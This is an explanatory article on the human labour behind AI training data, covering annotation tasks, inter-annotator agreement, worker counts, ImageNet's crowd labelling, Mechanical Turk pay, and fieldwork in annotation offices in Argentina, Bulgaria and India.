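# Data labour in AI: the work of annotators and dataset builders, and how it is documented

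## What data labour is and why it is called invisible

Data labour is the human work of collecting, labelling, writing, ranking and checking the data that developers use to train and test AI systems. Most current systems use machine learning, in which engineers give a program a large number of examples and adjust it until its outputs come close to the ones they want, instead of writing out rules for it to follow. People have to find or make those examples, and usually have to decide the right output for each one. "Data worker" is the general term for anyone who does this work, from a student tagging photographs on a phone to a physician grading a chatbot's medical advice. An annotator is a data worker who attaches labels, scores or corrections to data.

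Writing about data labour very often has the word "invisible" in its title. A recent example is *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study that the Aapti Institute wrote for GIZ, Germany's development agency. The word covers several complaints. Some writers mean that the public never sees the workers. Others mean that nobody recognises the workers' skill or pays for all of their hours, or that their influence on the finished system leaves no trace.

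### One scan, from the archive to the model

Suppose a company wants a model that flags possible tumours on chest scans. The company is the requester, which means it commissions the data. Its staff write the annotation guidelines, the instructions for when annotators should apply each label, including whether a faint shadow a few millimetres across counts as a possible tumour. A dataset builder decides how many scans to include, and from which hospitals and kinds of patient. A collector takes the scans from a hospital's archive, removes the names and discards the blurred ones.

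An annotator then opens one scan in a labelling tool, marks it positive or negative, and may outline the suspicious patch. A second annotator may label the same scan without seeing the first label. If the two labels differ, a reviewer picks one, a step dataset builders call adjudication.

During training, software runs the scan through the model, compares the model's prediction with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the next prediction is closer. The dataset builder keeps some labelled scans out of training, and the developers use those to score the finished model. Evaluators then test it on new scans, and its mistakes lead to another round of collection and labelling. For this reason, *Development of AI* (Rani, Gobel and Dhir, 2024), a brief by staff of the International Labour Organization (ILO), describes the process as a loop. A model's performance also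 drifts under conditions that its training data did not cover, as GIZ notes, so the checking has to continue.

### Ground truth and agreement

The label that comes out of adjudication becomes part of the ground truth, the set of labels that developers use to train and score a model. Unless the dataset builder compared the scan with a biopsy, "truth" means whatever the annotators and the reviewer settled on, and a model loses points for correct answers when those labels are wrong.

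Often no outside check exists, so dataset builders fall back on asking whether annotators agree with one another. This is inter-annotator agreement. The raw percentage can mislead, because two people who both say "negative" nearly all the time will agree a great deal without looking very hard. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

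Suppose two annotators label the same 100 scans. Each marks 20 positive, and they agree on 80 scans. So they both marked 10 scans positive and 70 negative, and each marked 10 positive that the other marked negative. If they had assigned positives at random at the same rate, they would both mark 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the scans positive and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 negative, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

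This pair agreed on 80% of the scans, which is only three-eighths of the way from the agreement expected by chance to perfect agreement. They agreed on 10 of the 30 scans that at least one of them flagged, and those 30 are the ones that matter most for a tumour detector.

Kappa depends on how common the positives are, so comparing kappas across datasets is risky. If each annotator had marked 50 of the 100 scans positive and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.6. A high kappa also shows only that annotators are consistent, since two people following the same bad guideline can agree perfectly.

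### The tasks and who employs the people

The most familiar task is labelling images, which includes marking scans. For driving systems, annotators draw boundaries round the objects in a street scene. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who has labelled images since 2018, told AFP (2025) that annotators have to zoom in on the wounds of dead people to outline them. Other annotators transcribe speech or tag sounds such as a siren or a laugh. Moderators sort violent and abusive material, and their decisions can also serve as training data for automatic filters. For language models, annotators compare answers and choose the better one, which produces preference data, and some professionals write rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for grading an answer.

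Much of the work consists of producing raw material. Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, describe tasks in which workers read passages aloud, upload selfies, or photograph the rooms and objects in their homes. Companies now also pay people to film themselves doing household chores, and use the footage to train robots. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) adds recordings of people debugging code or switching between apps, which developers use to train software agents. Sometimes data workers do the work that a product's software is supposed to do. Williams and Miceli describe workers in Madagascar who watched security-camera feeds day and night for a product that its sellers advertised as AI.

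Workers may do the same task under very different arrangements. A crowd platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk splits a job into small tasks and offers them to many remote workers, who are independent contractors paid by the task. An outsourcing firm employs annotators, usually in an office and often on short contracts, and sells their work to requesters. Sama in Kenya and Uganda and CloudFactory in Nepal are examples. According to GIZ, office workers have somewhat more stability than platform workers and can talk to each other and organise, but they also have supervisors, quality auditors and rigid hours.

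An expert marketplace hires professionals by the hour or the task. *Teaching AI to think* (Cunningham, 2026), an article for the hiring company Deel, gives a pay range from $15 an hour for annotators in the Philippines to $100 for physicians. Hospital and laboratory staff label data within a salaried job or on top of it, and volunteers do it unpaid because they care about the language or the science. GIZ's list of six business models follows the supply chains of technology companies, so it includes Uber drivers who label data through the driver app but not volunteers.

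### How many people do this

Nobody knows precisely how many people do data labour. AFP writes of "millions" of people feeding data to AI models, and the evidence doesn't support a much more exact figure. The much larger numbers in circulation cover online gig work of every kind. The two main attempts to count that work are *How Many Online Workers are there in the World?* (Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany, 2021) and the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023). Oxford Economics and Cunningham offer narrower counts that are closer to data labour itself.

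| Group | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People who did any online gig task in the past year | 435 million | World Bank, survey method |
| Worker profiles on online platforms | 163 million | Kässi and colleagues |
| Individual people behind registered profiles | 154 million | World Bank, web-data method |
| Active online gig workers | about 52 million | World Bank, web-data method |
| Profiles that have ever obtained work | 19 million | Kässi and colleagues |
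| Profiles with 10 projects or $1,000 earned | 5 million | Kässi and colleagues |
| People earning from annotation in the United States, 2024 | about 200,000 | Oxford Economics |
| "AI trainers" worldwide, end of 2025 | more than 70,000 | Cunningham |

Estimates of the number of data workers differ mostly because they define the work differently. In *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli (2023) noted that the World Bank's term covers freelancing as well as micro-tasks, so a web designer counts the same as someone who tags images. Even among the narrow counts, Cunningham's total for the world is about a third of Oxford Economics' total for one country. Cunningham counts people in a particular job at some 600 organisations, while Oxford Economics includes everyone who earned anything from annotation, estimating their number from industry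 revenue and data from Scale AI, a company that sells annotation.

The totals also differ because the methods differ. Kässi and colleagues listed 351 platforms, found the number of registered workers for 162 of them, and predicted the rest from each website's popularity. The number of profiles doesn't match the number of workers, because freelancers in the surveys they drew on were active on 1.83 platforms on average, while other accounts had several people working behind them. They had figures from only seven platforms for the share of profiles that had ever obtained work.

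The World Bank's team inferred activity from website visits instead, and got a much higher active share. Its chapter gives 52 million active workers in one place and 60 million in another. The 435 million comes from a separate survey of 7,015 internet users in 17 countries, which the team scaled up to the world. Respondents counted if they had done any short online task for pay in the last twelve months, even for one afternoon. When the team compared its results with labour-force data for Vietnam and the Philippines, its figures for people who live mainly off such work were within about 20%, but its figures for everyone who does it were more than four times too high. The 435 million therefore looks like an upper limit, well above the true number.

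The number of data workers can't be estimated by taking a fraction of these totals, which include people who do other kinds of work but omit many data workers. Kässi and colleagues leave out business process outsourcing, where many annotators work, and hospital staff and volunteers don't find their data work through gig platforms.

### What stays out of sight

The idea of invisible work comes from the sociology of housework. In *Invisible Work* (1987), Kaplan Daniels started from the everyday notion that work is what you have to do to get paid. This notion leaves out unpaid work in the home and much of the effort that holds daily life and institutions together. Kaplan Daniels argued that people fail to recognise these activities as work, and that the lack of pay and respect follows from this. Later scholars applied the term to many other kinds of labour without agreeing on what it meant,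 as Erin Hatton observed in *Mechanisms of invisibility* (2017).

Taken strictly, the original idea fits only part of data labour, because annotators on crowd platforms are paid, though badly. It better fits unpaid people, such as web users who prove they are human by picking out objects in a grid of pictures and so help to train image recognition. Williams and Miceli count these users' unpaid work as a separate layer of invisibility.

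Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, argued that no work is inherently visible or invisible. They argued that we judge whether work has happened from indicators such as straining muscles or a finished object, and that people negotiate over which indicators count. The hosts of the podcast Talking About Organizations identify three situations in the article. In the first, people see the product but not the worker, as with a domestic servant whom the household treats as a "non-person". In the second, they see the worker but not the work, as with nurses, much of whose care is never recorded. In the third, they see neither. Crowd workers who label data for a chatbot are in the servant's position, while a doctor who labels scans between appointments is closer to the nurse's.

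This version seems more useful for data labour because it raises the question of who fails to see the annotators. It is mostly the users and buyers of the finished system. Managers do see them, as GIZ reports cameras in annotation offices and software that logs every action and flags idle minutes.

The anthropologist Mary L. Gray and the computational social scientist Siddharth Suri named roughly this situation "ghost work" in their 2019 book of that title. Williams and Miceli summarise it as the undervalued human labour, done in short on-demand tasks, that builds and maintains the automation of websites and apps. The interface looks like software and hides the person doing the work. "We're like ghosts," one worker told AFP. An interviewee of ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, complained instead about credit, saying that data workers do the manual part but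 "they get the credit for the intelligence". Workers' skills can also go unseen. An ILO survey cited in eTrade for all's *The Artificial Intelligence illusion* found that many crowd workers had degrees, often in science and engineering, but did routine tasks that made little use of their education.

Casilli (2025), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes invisible work from "inconspicuous production", a phrase the legal scholar Jethro Lieberman introduced in 1970 as an inversion of Thorstein Veblen's "conspicuous consumption". Casilli uses "invisible work" for whole occupations that are undervalued, and "inconspicuous production" for the unnoticed chores in every job, such as a lawyer's filing. A worker on Mechanical Turk is paid for visible tasks, but on this account the time spent training, searching for the next task and sorting out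 payment problems goes unnoticed and unpaid.

Casilli also argues that the inconspicuous part is the hardest to automate, and that AI will therefore always depend on human data. The evidence for this is dated. Language models can now answer one of the examples, a 2020 question about how many feet fit in a shoe, and developers now train models on much mathematics and code using automatic checkers instead of a human label for every answer. So far, though, demand for people has not fallen. Cunningham reports that cross-border hiring of AI trainers grew by 283% in 2025.

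Data workers' influence on the model is harder to see than any of this. GIZ describes each annotation as a small decision that carries somebody's judgement into the model. In the kappa example, the annotators disagreed on 20 of 100 scans, and a reviewer chose which label the model would learn for each. Unless the dataset builder keeps the individual votes, those 20 labels look exactly like the other 80 in the finished file. The annotators may not see their influence either. Participants in GIZ's consultation on Africa said that workers draw boxes and polygons without being told what the dataset is for, which leaves them no way to judge which of their mistakes would matter.

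## ImageNet and the crowd workers who labelled it

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that computer scientists at Princeton began building in 2007. For more than a decade, researchers used it to train and compare image-recognition systems. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled the photographs. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) classes this labelling as ghost work. The builders described their procedure in enough detail for a reader to trace a photograph from the search engine to the finished file.

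### From the dictionary to the photograph

The categories came from WordNet, a database of English that groups words with the same meaning and arranges the groups in a tree. "Husky" sits under "working dog", which sits under "dog", and so on up to "mammal". WordNet has about 80,000 noun groups, and in *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out to illustrate most of them with 500 to 1,000 pictures each. At the time of the paper, they had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories.

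The team collected candidate images by searching for WordNet's words on Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr, the search engines listed in ImageNet (2009), the project's own short summary. Each engine returned only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so the team also searched for variants such as "whippet dog" and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidates per category on average, but only about one search result in ten matched the category, and people had to pick those out.

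Requesters on Mechanical Turk, which Amazon launched in 2005, set the price of each task and approved or rejected the submitted work. An ImageNet worker saw a set of candidate pictures and the definition of one category, with a link to Wikipedia, and marked the pictures that contained an object in that category. The team encouraged workers to include pictures in which the object was partly hidden or surrounded by other things.

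Workers therefore judged only whether a picture contained the thing the team had searched for, and did not choose the label themselves. A worker looking at a dog on a sofa could truthfully answer yes to both "dog" and "sofa", so the label would depend on which search had turned up the picture. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), a study of the dataset, finds that seemingly harmless details of this kind significantly affected its contents.

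### How many votes a picture needed

Several workers voted independently on whether each picture showed the intended category, and the team kept it only if a convincing majority said yes. Almost anyone can recognise a cat, but far fewer people can recognise a Burmese cat, so a fixed number of votes would have been more than needed for cats and too few for Burmese cats.

Deng and colleagues dealt with this by first taking a random sample of pictures from each category and asking at least ten workers to vote on each one. From these votes they calculated how likely a picture was to be a good example after any given combination of yes and no. For the remaining pictures, they went on collecting votes until this confidence score reached a preset threshold. Part of their table for two categories looks like this:

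| Votes so far | Confidence for "cat" | Confidence for "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 0.46 | 0.49 |

With a threshold of 0.85, one yes vote would be enough to accept a picture as a cat, but a Burmese cat would need three in a row. If the third worker said no, confidence in the Burmese cat label would fall to 0.68 and the picture would go to more workers.

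The paper doesn't explain how the team decided which pictures in the first sample were good. Presumably the majority of the ten or more votes settled it, in which case the table measures how well a few workers predict what a larger group would say. The team also ran a separate check, in which other people reviewed the pictures in 80 categories and found 99.7% of them correct on average. That result is strong, but it covers only the accepted pictures and doesn't measure how many good ones the voting rejected.

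The paper also prints the votes of six workers on three pictures that might show Burmese cats. All six accepted one picture, four accepted another, and three accepted the third. If the picture with four votes passes, it goes into the dataset with the same label as the unanimous one and no record of the two objections. Two of the workers said yes to everything, and one said yes only to the unanimous picture. The procedure gave every vote the same weight, though that last worker may have been careless or may have been the only one who knew what a Burmese cat looks like.

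ImageNet's builders used disagreement among workers to measure how hard a category was, but they didn't ask who disagreed or why. Some later datasets, such as DICES, keep each annotator's answer. In ImageNet, the average category kept about 600 of more than 10,000 candidate pictures. The finished collection doesn't include the votes that removed the rest, so most of the workers' agreement is missing too.

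### What the paper tells about the workers

Deng and colleagues call the workers "users". They write that "human users make mistakes and not all users follow the instructions", and that users disagree about subtle categories. In describing how they built the dataset, they don't mention what the workers earned, how many there were, or what languages they read. Five years later, the team repeated the passage about mistakes and instructions almost word for word in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), their paper on the competition that grew out of the dataset.

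According to later accounts of the project, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries filtered more than 160 million candidate pictures between July 2008 and April 2010, leaving roughly 14 million. Because the workers were so spread out, it would help to know how many of them read the English definitions easily, or came from places where people keep Burmese cats.

### The "person" categories

The 2009 paper covered twelve branches of WordNet, among them mammals, vehicles and fruit. The team later added a branch for people, again using WordNet's nouns. In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew wide attention in their essay *Excavating AI* to the fact that ImageNet contained photographs of strangers from the web under slurs and words such as "loser" and "kleptomaniac".

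The maintainers responded by reviewing the whole branch. They withdrew more than half of its categories as offensive or sensitive, and judged that few of the rest described anything recognisable in a photograph. They blamed much of the problem on WordNet's dated vocabulary and their own attempt to illustrate every noun in it.

The ImageNet team chose the list of words used as labels, and the photographs of people came from search engines. A worker who mistakes a Siamese cat for a Burmese has made an error that a better-informed worker would have avoided. No amount of knowledge helps with the label "kleptomaniac", because a photograph can't show whether someone is one.

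The workers had some part in it, since their votes decided which pictures were included. If most of them had rejected every picture, the category would have stayed empty, and Deng and colleagues had already noticed that in some categories no picture won a majority. But in the task, workers could say only whether a picture fitted the word. They had no way to object to the word itself, which the requester had set, as clients usually do in outsourced annotation.

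### What Mechanical Turk paid

The best measurements of pay on Mechanical Turk come from some years after ImageNet, so they describe the platform rather than this project. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, calculated hourly earnings from the logs of a browser plug-in that workers had installed. Between September 2014 and January 2017, the plug-in recorded when 2,676 workers accepted 3.8 million tasks and when they submitted or returned them. The median worker earned $1.77 an hour and the mean was $3.13. About 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

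Part of the reason is unpaid time, which Hara and colleagues divided into three kinds:

- **Returned tasks.** Workers gave back 12.8% of tasks unfinished, for no pay. Leaving out all tasks that paid nothing raises the median rate per task from $2.54 an hour to $3.31.
- **Gaps between tasks.** Counting the short gaps in which workers searched or waited for a page to load lowers the median worker's rate from $2.11 to $1.99, on a method that counts overlapping tasks only once.
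- **Rejected tasks.** Requesters rejected 0.6% of the tasks whose outcome the plug-in captured, so rejections cost very little working time directly.

The first two effects are hard to measure precisely. Returned tasks account for nearly a third of the recorded hours, but workers often accepted several tasks at once to stop others from taking them, so the same minute could count more than once. Merging the overlaps cuts the total from 143,981 hours to 98,427. The estimate of search time is probably too low, because the method ignores any gap longer than a minute. The pay was very low however one counts the time. Dividing all the recorded earnings by the merged hours plus the short gaps gives about $2.50 an hour.

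Rejections also did harm that the hourly figure doesn't measure. Many requesters accepted only workers with a high approval rating, so a few rejections could shut someone out of later work. Hara and colleagues suggest that workers may have returned tasks they were unsure about to protect their ratings, in which case they would not have been paid for the time they had spent on them.

The average across requesters was $11.58 an hour, but a small number of low payers posted a large share of the tasks. In In These Times' *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, Krista Pawloski, who started in 2008 by tagging photographs during maternity leave, describes requesters who used pseudonyms and could refuse to pay without consequences. Pawloski was fairly sure that Google was the client for one job, which involved saying "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times.

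Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026, according to the notice on the platform's website, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). The company had stopped accepting new customers in July, as The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reported, and gave no reason beyond an "assessment". Its documentation still advertised more than 500,000 workers, but Amazon hasn't said how many were active at the end.

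In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) recalls that most of the workers she came across heard about the closure from one another, about a month before it happened. Kauffman once worked on Mechanical Turk full time and later became an organiser with Turkopticon, a group in which workers review requesters and help each other with suspended accounts. Much of the work has moved to competitors such as Prolific, Scale AI and Mercor.

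### How requesters picture the workers

For *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), Rothschild, Wang and colleagues interviewed 52 requesters in the United States, 46 of whom had used Mechanical Turk. Most had only a vague idea of who did their tasks. They spoke of "the general public" or "random" people, and one called the workers "strangers on the platform".

Requesters praised good data, but none of the 52 described a worker as good. When the data was bad, they talked about "bad actors" who cheated or clicked at random for the money. Some academics seemed to resent that people took part in their studies to get paid, even though the platform is for paid work.

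Since requesters couldn't see the workers, they relied on indirect signs of quality, the "proxies" of the title. They asked for approval ratings of at least 95%, 98% or 99%, and for 50 or 1,000 earlier tasks. Some checked whether the worker had pasted text or finished suspiciously fast. Others took the most common answer as correct and rejected submissions that differed from it, which meant refusing to pay for them. ImageNet's procedure only dropped the minority's votes from the data.

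Requesters probably caused some of the bad data. Of those who explained how they estimated the length of a task, twelve guessed and only three ran a formal pilot with workers. Eleven set the pay at whatever amount felt right. Someone who draws boxes round objects all day will be much faster than a requester who has tried it a few times, so a minimum-time check marks the experienced worker as a cheat. A requester who sees only the answers can't easily tell whether a bad answer came from confusing instructions or a lazy worker.

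Students on a methods course recruited the 52 participants through sources such as platform forums and professional networks, so the sample doesn't represent requesters in general. The study also relies on the participants' own accounts of what they did. Cheating certainly happened, and the study doesn't show that the requesters were wrong about it.

### Workers who use language models

Since 2022, requesters have worried that workers hand the task to a chatbot. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper. They trained a classifier to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's, and it flagged between 15 and 21 of the 46 summaries, depending on how strict they made it, which is the source of the often-repeated estimate of 33–46%. The estimate comes from 44 people doing one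 task, which the researchers picked partly because ChatGPT does it easily, but The Next Web reported it as applying to Mechanical Turk workers in general.

The last figure for Mechanical Turk is much higher. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Mechanical Turk and Prolific in the summer of 2025. They flagged people who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. That was 84% of the 49 respondents on Mechanical Turk and 8% of the 50 on Prolific.

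Xu and Malkin could not confirm individual cases. Some of the Mechanical Turk respondents may have been working together, since 41% had closely related internet addresses. When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting for another group on the platform, 29% of the responses were useless, such as a bare "yes" to an open question. The 84% figure probably reflects the platform's decline as much as chatbot use.

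The newest evidence is direct but covers only Prolific. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (October 2026), Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their records on the platform. Workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of 712,930 submissions, and the rate didn't rise over more than three years. About 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission, but 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

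The true rate among these workers could be higher, because most of them also used other AI services, and the researchers didn't collect those histories. But people who use ChatGPT every week are more likely than most to use it at work. Sehgal and colleagues used a language model to classify which chats counted as help, and its labels agreed with human annotators' on a test set with a kappa of 0.76.

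These are mostly research studies, so the 1% may not apply to labelling. But about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which is the form most labels take. Prolific's detector checks only open-ended text.

Requesters are not very good at spotting workers who use language models. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of these had noticed workers using language models, and the signs they cited most often were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion. Yet in Xu and Malkin's surveys, suspected users took a median of ten minutes and everyone else took six, although the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 44 researchers, 17 had rejected submissions on such grounds and 17 had blocked workers,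 so someone who simply writes fluent, generic English could lose their pay and their approval rating.

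## Annotation offices in Argentina, Bulgaria and India: who decides what a label means

Requesters on Mechanical Turk rarely knew who did their tasks. In an annotation office, the client's instructions pass through managers who know the annotators by name, and annotators who are unsure about a label can ask someone. Several researchers have spent time in these offices and observed who answers those questions.

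### How questions travelled in Buenos Aires and Sofia

In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied two companies that annotate images for clients. They observed the work for several weeks in mid-2019 and held 24 interviews. Both companies practise impact sourcing, meaning they deliberately hire poor or vulnerable people and sell their work cheaply. The Buenos Aires office employed about 200 data workers, mostly young people from slums in and around the city, on steady wages of $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum. The Sofia company had three salaried staff and about 60 freelancers, nearly all refugees from the Middle East, who earned a set amount per picture or annotation.

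The researchers chose such companies partly because they expected power to be easier to see there and partly because these companies were the most willing to let them in. They also interviewed managers of annotation companies in Iraq, Kenya and India, and staff at a Berlin company that buys labelled images.

Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires (all names are pseudonyms), said that an annotator who is unsure about a label asks the reviewer, who asks the team leader, who asks the quality assurance department, which asks the client's contact person. In both offices, people settled doubts this way more often than by discussing them with each other or comparing several annotators' answers. When the researchers asked what "quality" meant, interviewees in every location said, in various ways, that it meant doing what the client expects.

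Annotators often had little besides the instructions to guide them. On one project in Sofia, they outlined dents and scratches in pictures of cars and graded the damage. Eva, the company's founder, believed the client was building an app for insurers. Ali, who picked and briefed the annotators and checked their outlines every day, didn't know what the pictures were for and hadn't asked.

### Is an SUV a car?

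In Buenos Aires, a large local corporation was trying out several annotation companies before signing a contract with one of them. It sent each company camera footage of a petrol station and asked it to count and classify the vehicles driving in, but supplied no list of labels.

Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst started on the first video, which was an hour long. They tried to count everything, and within minutes some of them had lost track. The leader suggested fixing the categories first, so that each annotator could count only one kind of vehicle. They quickly agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. Then the annotators proposed pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and the leader and the analyst approved them. It was still unclear whether an SUV could count as a car, or whether ambulances and police cars needed their own categories. "We are not really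 used to this kind of ambiguity," Elisabeth said.

The team couldn't settle these questions from the video, because the right categories depend on what the client wants the counts for. Nati, the quality analyst, said the team tried to think as the client would and guess what it would value. Miceli and colleagues see this as a sign of how strong the client's authority was, since it guided the team even without instructions. That seems right, but guessing the purpose was also a sensible way to choose between "car" and "SUV".

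Giving each annotator one category saved time, but Nati pointed out that nobody would then check the counts. There were too few reviewers, and the client wouldn't pay for cross-checking. Without a second count, the team couldn't measure inter-annotator agreement.

*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) describes what looks like the same project. The client also wanted the labels in "neutral Spanish", so the team argued about which of their everyday words for vehicles were too Argentine. It was the only project the researchers observed at this company in which workers helped create the categories.

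Elisabeth also recalled an earlier disagreement. The client had given clear instructions, and she was certain she had understood them, until the client replied, "No, that's all wrong!" She concluded that she had been wrong all along, apparently without considering that the client might be mistaken. The paper doesn't describe the labels, so readers can't judge who had the better case.

### Seven ethnicities and no questions

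In another project in Sofia, annotators labelled private-looking snapshots for a facial recognition model for mobile phones. They drew a box round each face and chose a sex, an age group and an ethnicity. In an email, the client allowed seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". There was no label for people from the Middle East, where nearly all the annotators came from. The age groups "baby" (0–2) and "boy or girl" (2–16) both included two-year-olds.

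Ali was surprised that the researchers kept asking how anyone could tell these things from a photograph. "It's not difficult, it's easy!" he said, zooming in on a face to look for wrinkles. No annotator had asked him a question about the project. Eva said that when in doubt, they usually obeyed the client, whose interpretation usually made the most sense. Anna, an intern assessing the company's social impact, suspected that clients preferred a supplier that "doesn't ask too many questions".

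Miceli and colleagues explain this with "symbolic power", the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for the authority to impose meanings that people then come to see as natural. They argue that the annotators accepted that the labels were self-evident and that the client knew best.

The interviews are fairly weak evidence of what the annotators believed. Most annotators in Sofia spoke limited English, the language of the interviews, and a colleague sometimes interpreted. Miceli and colleagues acknowledge that some people simplified their answers as a result. Someone who calls the work "easy" in these circumstances may be avoiding a difficult conversation about a client. The interviews are better evidence of what the annotators did, which was to apply the list without objecting.

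### What the instructions took for granted

For their later study, Miceli and Posada collected 210 instruction documents from the Argentine company and from three platforms operating in Venezuela, which they call Clickrating, Tasksource and Workerhub. They also drew on 55 interviews, 41 of them with data workers. They take the term "dispositif" from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who used it for a network of texts, practices and objects that makes one way of seeing things appear to be the only one.

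Many of the documents assumed an American setting or a very simple world:

| Label or task | Instruction | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Race of a face | Choose White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian or Ambiguous | US racial categories apply everywhere |
| "Foreign language" | Any language other than English | The reader speaks English |
| "Mail truck" | All the examples are US Postal Service vehicles | The street is American |
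| Sex of a face | Male, Female, or Other if the box contains no face | Every face is visibly one or the other |
| "Pedestrian", first version | Includes people sitting on the ground, a bench or a ledge | Nobody lies down in the street |

The requester later added a label for pedestrians lying down, and told workers to use it for people sitting on the ground as well.

Hate speech caused more serious trouble. Workerhub's tasks defined it as an attack on a "protected attribute", which Miceli and Posada trace to US law. The definition leaves out economic class, for example. Gonzalo, a Venezuelan worker, said requesters would not regard a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, and would mark workers wrong for labelling it as hateful. The researchers found an antisemitic meme about Jews in an oven, a type of meme that requesters had told workers not to count as racist.

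The platforms used software to enforce the requesters' answers. The software showed workers the same item twice to check their consistency, compared their answers with labels the requester already had, and, according to the workers, compared them with other workers' answers. A worker who disagreed with the requester got the same low score as one who had misread the item. The instructions also contained warnings such as "accurate responses are required. Otherwise you will be banned".

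Banned workers could lose earnings as well as future work. The platforms paid out only once a worker had earned a minimum of between $5 and $12, and banned workers lost whatever they had not yet withdrawn. The Venezuelans in the study earned about $20 a week on average, when the national minimum wage was, by their account, about $1 a month. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a four-country study, found that platform work was the main income of three quarters of Venezuelan data workers, although over half of them had a university degree. They also couldn't count on finding more work elsewhere. At the time of the interviews for *Where does AI come from?* (2025), one platform was limiting Venezuelans to 10% of the tasks in international projects.

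Workers helped each other meet the requesters' standards. Most interviewed workers knew little English, so some wrote guides in Spanish that translated the categories and explained how to avoid a ban. If a popular guide was wrong, a platform that treated the most common answer as correct could reward everyone who followed it.

### Tasks, minutes and errors in two Indian centres

Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues found that in India clients also decided how fast annotators worked. For *Making Data Work Count* (2024), Chandhiramowuli spent 160 hours between June and August 2022 observing eight teams at two centres in smaller cities and towns, and interviewed senior team leaders and managers. She was then working at Google Research, and the company that ran the centres' projects had agreed to the study because it wanted to learn about good practice.

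One team of nearly 100 people supported checkout-free shops, most of which were in richer countries. Cameras and sensors recorded what each shopper picked up, and when the software couldn't work out the bill, an annotator in India watched the video and corrected it. Every week, the client specified how many annotators it wanted on each shift. It asked for the most on night shifts, when North American shops were busy.

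On projects with a steady supply of tasks, annotators entered their totals in a shared spreadsheet every hour. One team leader told them they could go to lunch only if they had done 25 tasks in the hour. Checkout tasks arrived irregularly, so managers measured those by average handling time, which is the total time spent divided by the number of tasks. A daily report marked each annotator green or red against a baseline agreed with the client. In the FES blog post *How is Data Work for AI Counted (and accounted for)*, Chandhiramowuli recalls a senior manager who called six seconds the "industry standard" for drawing a box round an object.

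If a quality checker changed an annotator's answer, the original answer counted as an error. The centres combined speed, accuracy and "goodwill" into a performance score from 1 to 4. Goodwill covered how compliant and helpful annotators were, and whether they often asked for time off.

To set a target, a team worked on a new dataset for about an hour, and the manager proposed their average speed to the client, who could refuse it. On a mapping project, the annotators managed 50 tasks an hour, but the client wanted 60 to 70. Managers found it hard to refuse because they were also asking the same clients for more work. One centre checked the quality of every checkout task at its own expense, hoping the client would later pay for the checkers.

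An hour's trial can't show how tired people get after doing the same task for weeks. The scores also credited each task to one person, although annotators constantly turned their screens to ask a neighbour whether a bottle was Coke or Dr Pepper. In one video, an adult came into a shop with three children, who ran between the aisles grabbing things that the adult then put back. Three or four annotators worked on the bill together, each following one child. The system could not record that they had shared the task.

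The accuracy score also gave annotators a reason to avoid hard questions. Teju matched products for price comparisons, which required people because the software couldn't settle ambiguous matches. Teju couldn't tell whether one item was a film or a video game, and several colleagues who looked at it weren't sure either. One of them advised skipping it, because if their accuracy dropped, the managers would call a meeting and lecture them.

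### From the contract to the worker

A centre that depends on one client has little room to argue about targets. SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that investigates multinationals, examines this dependence in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026). SOMO identified at least 30 intermediaries that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

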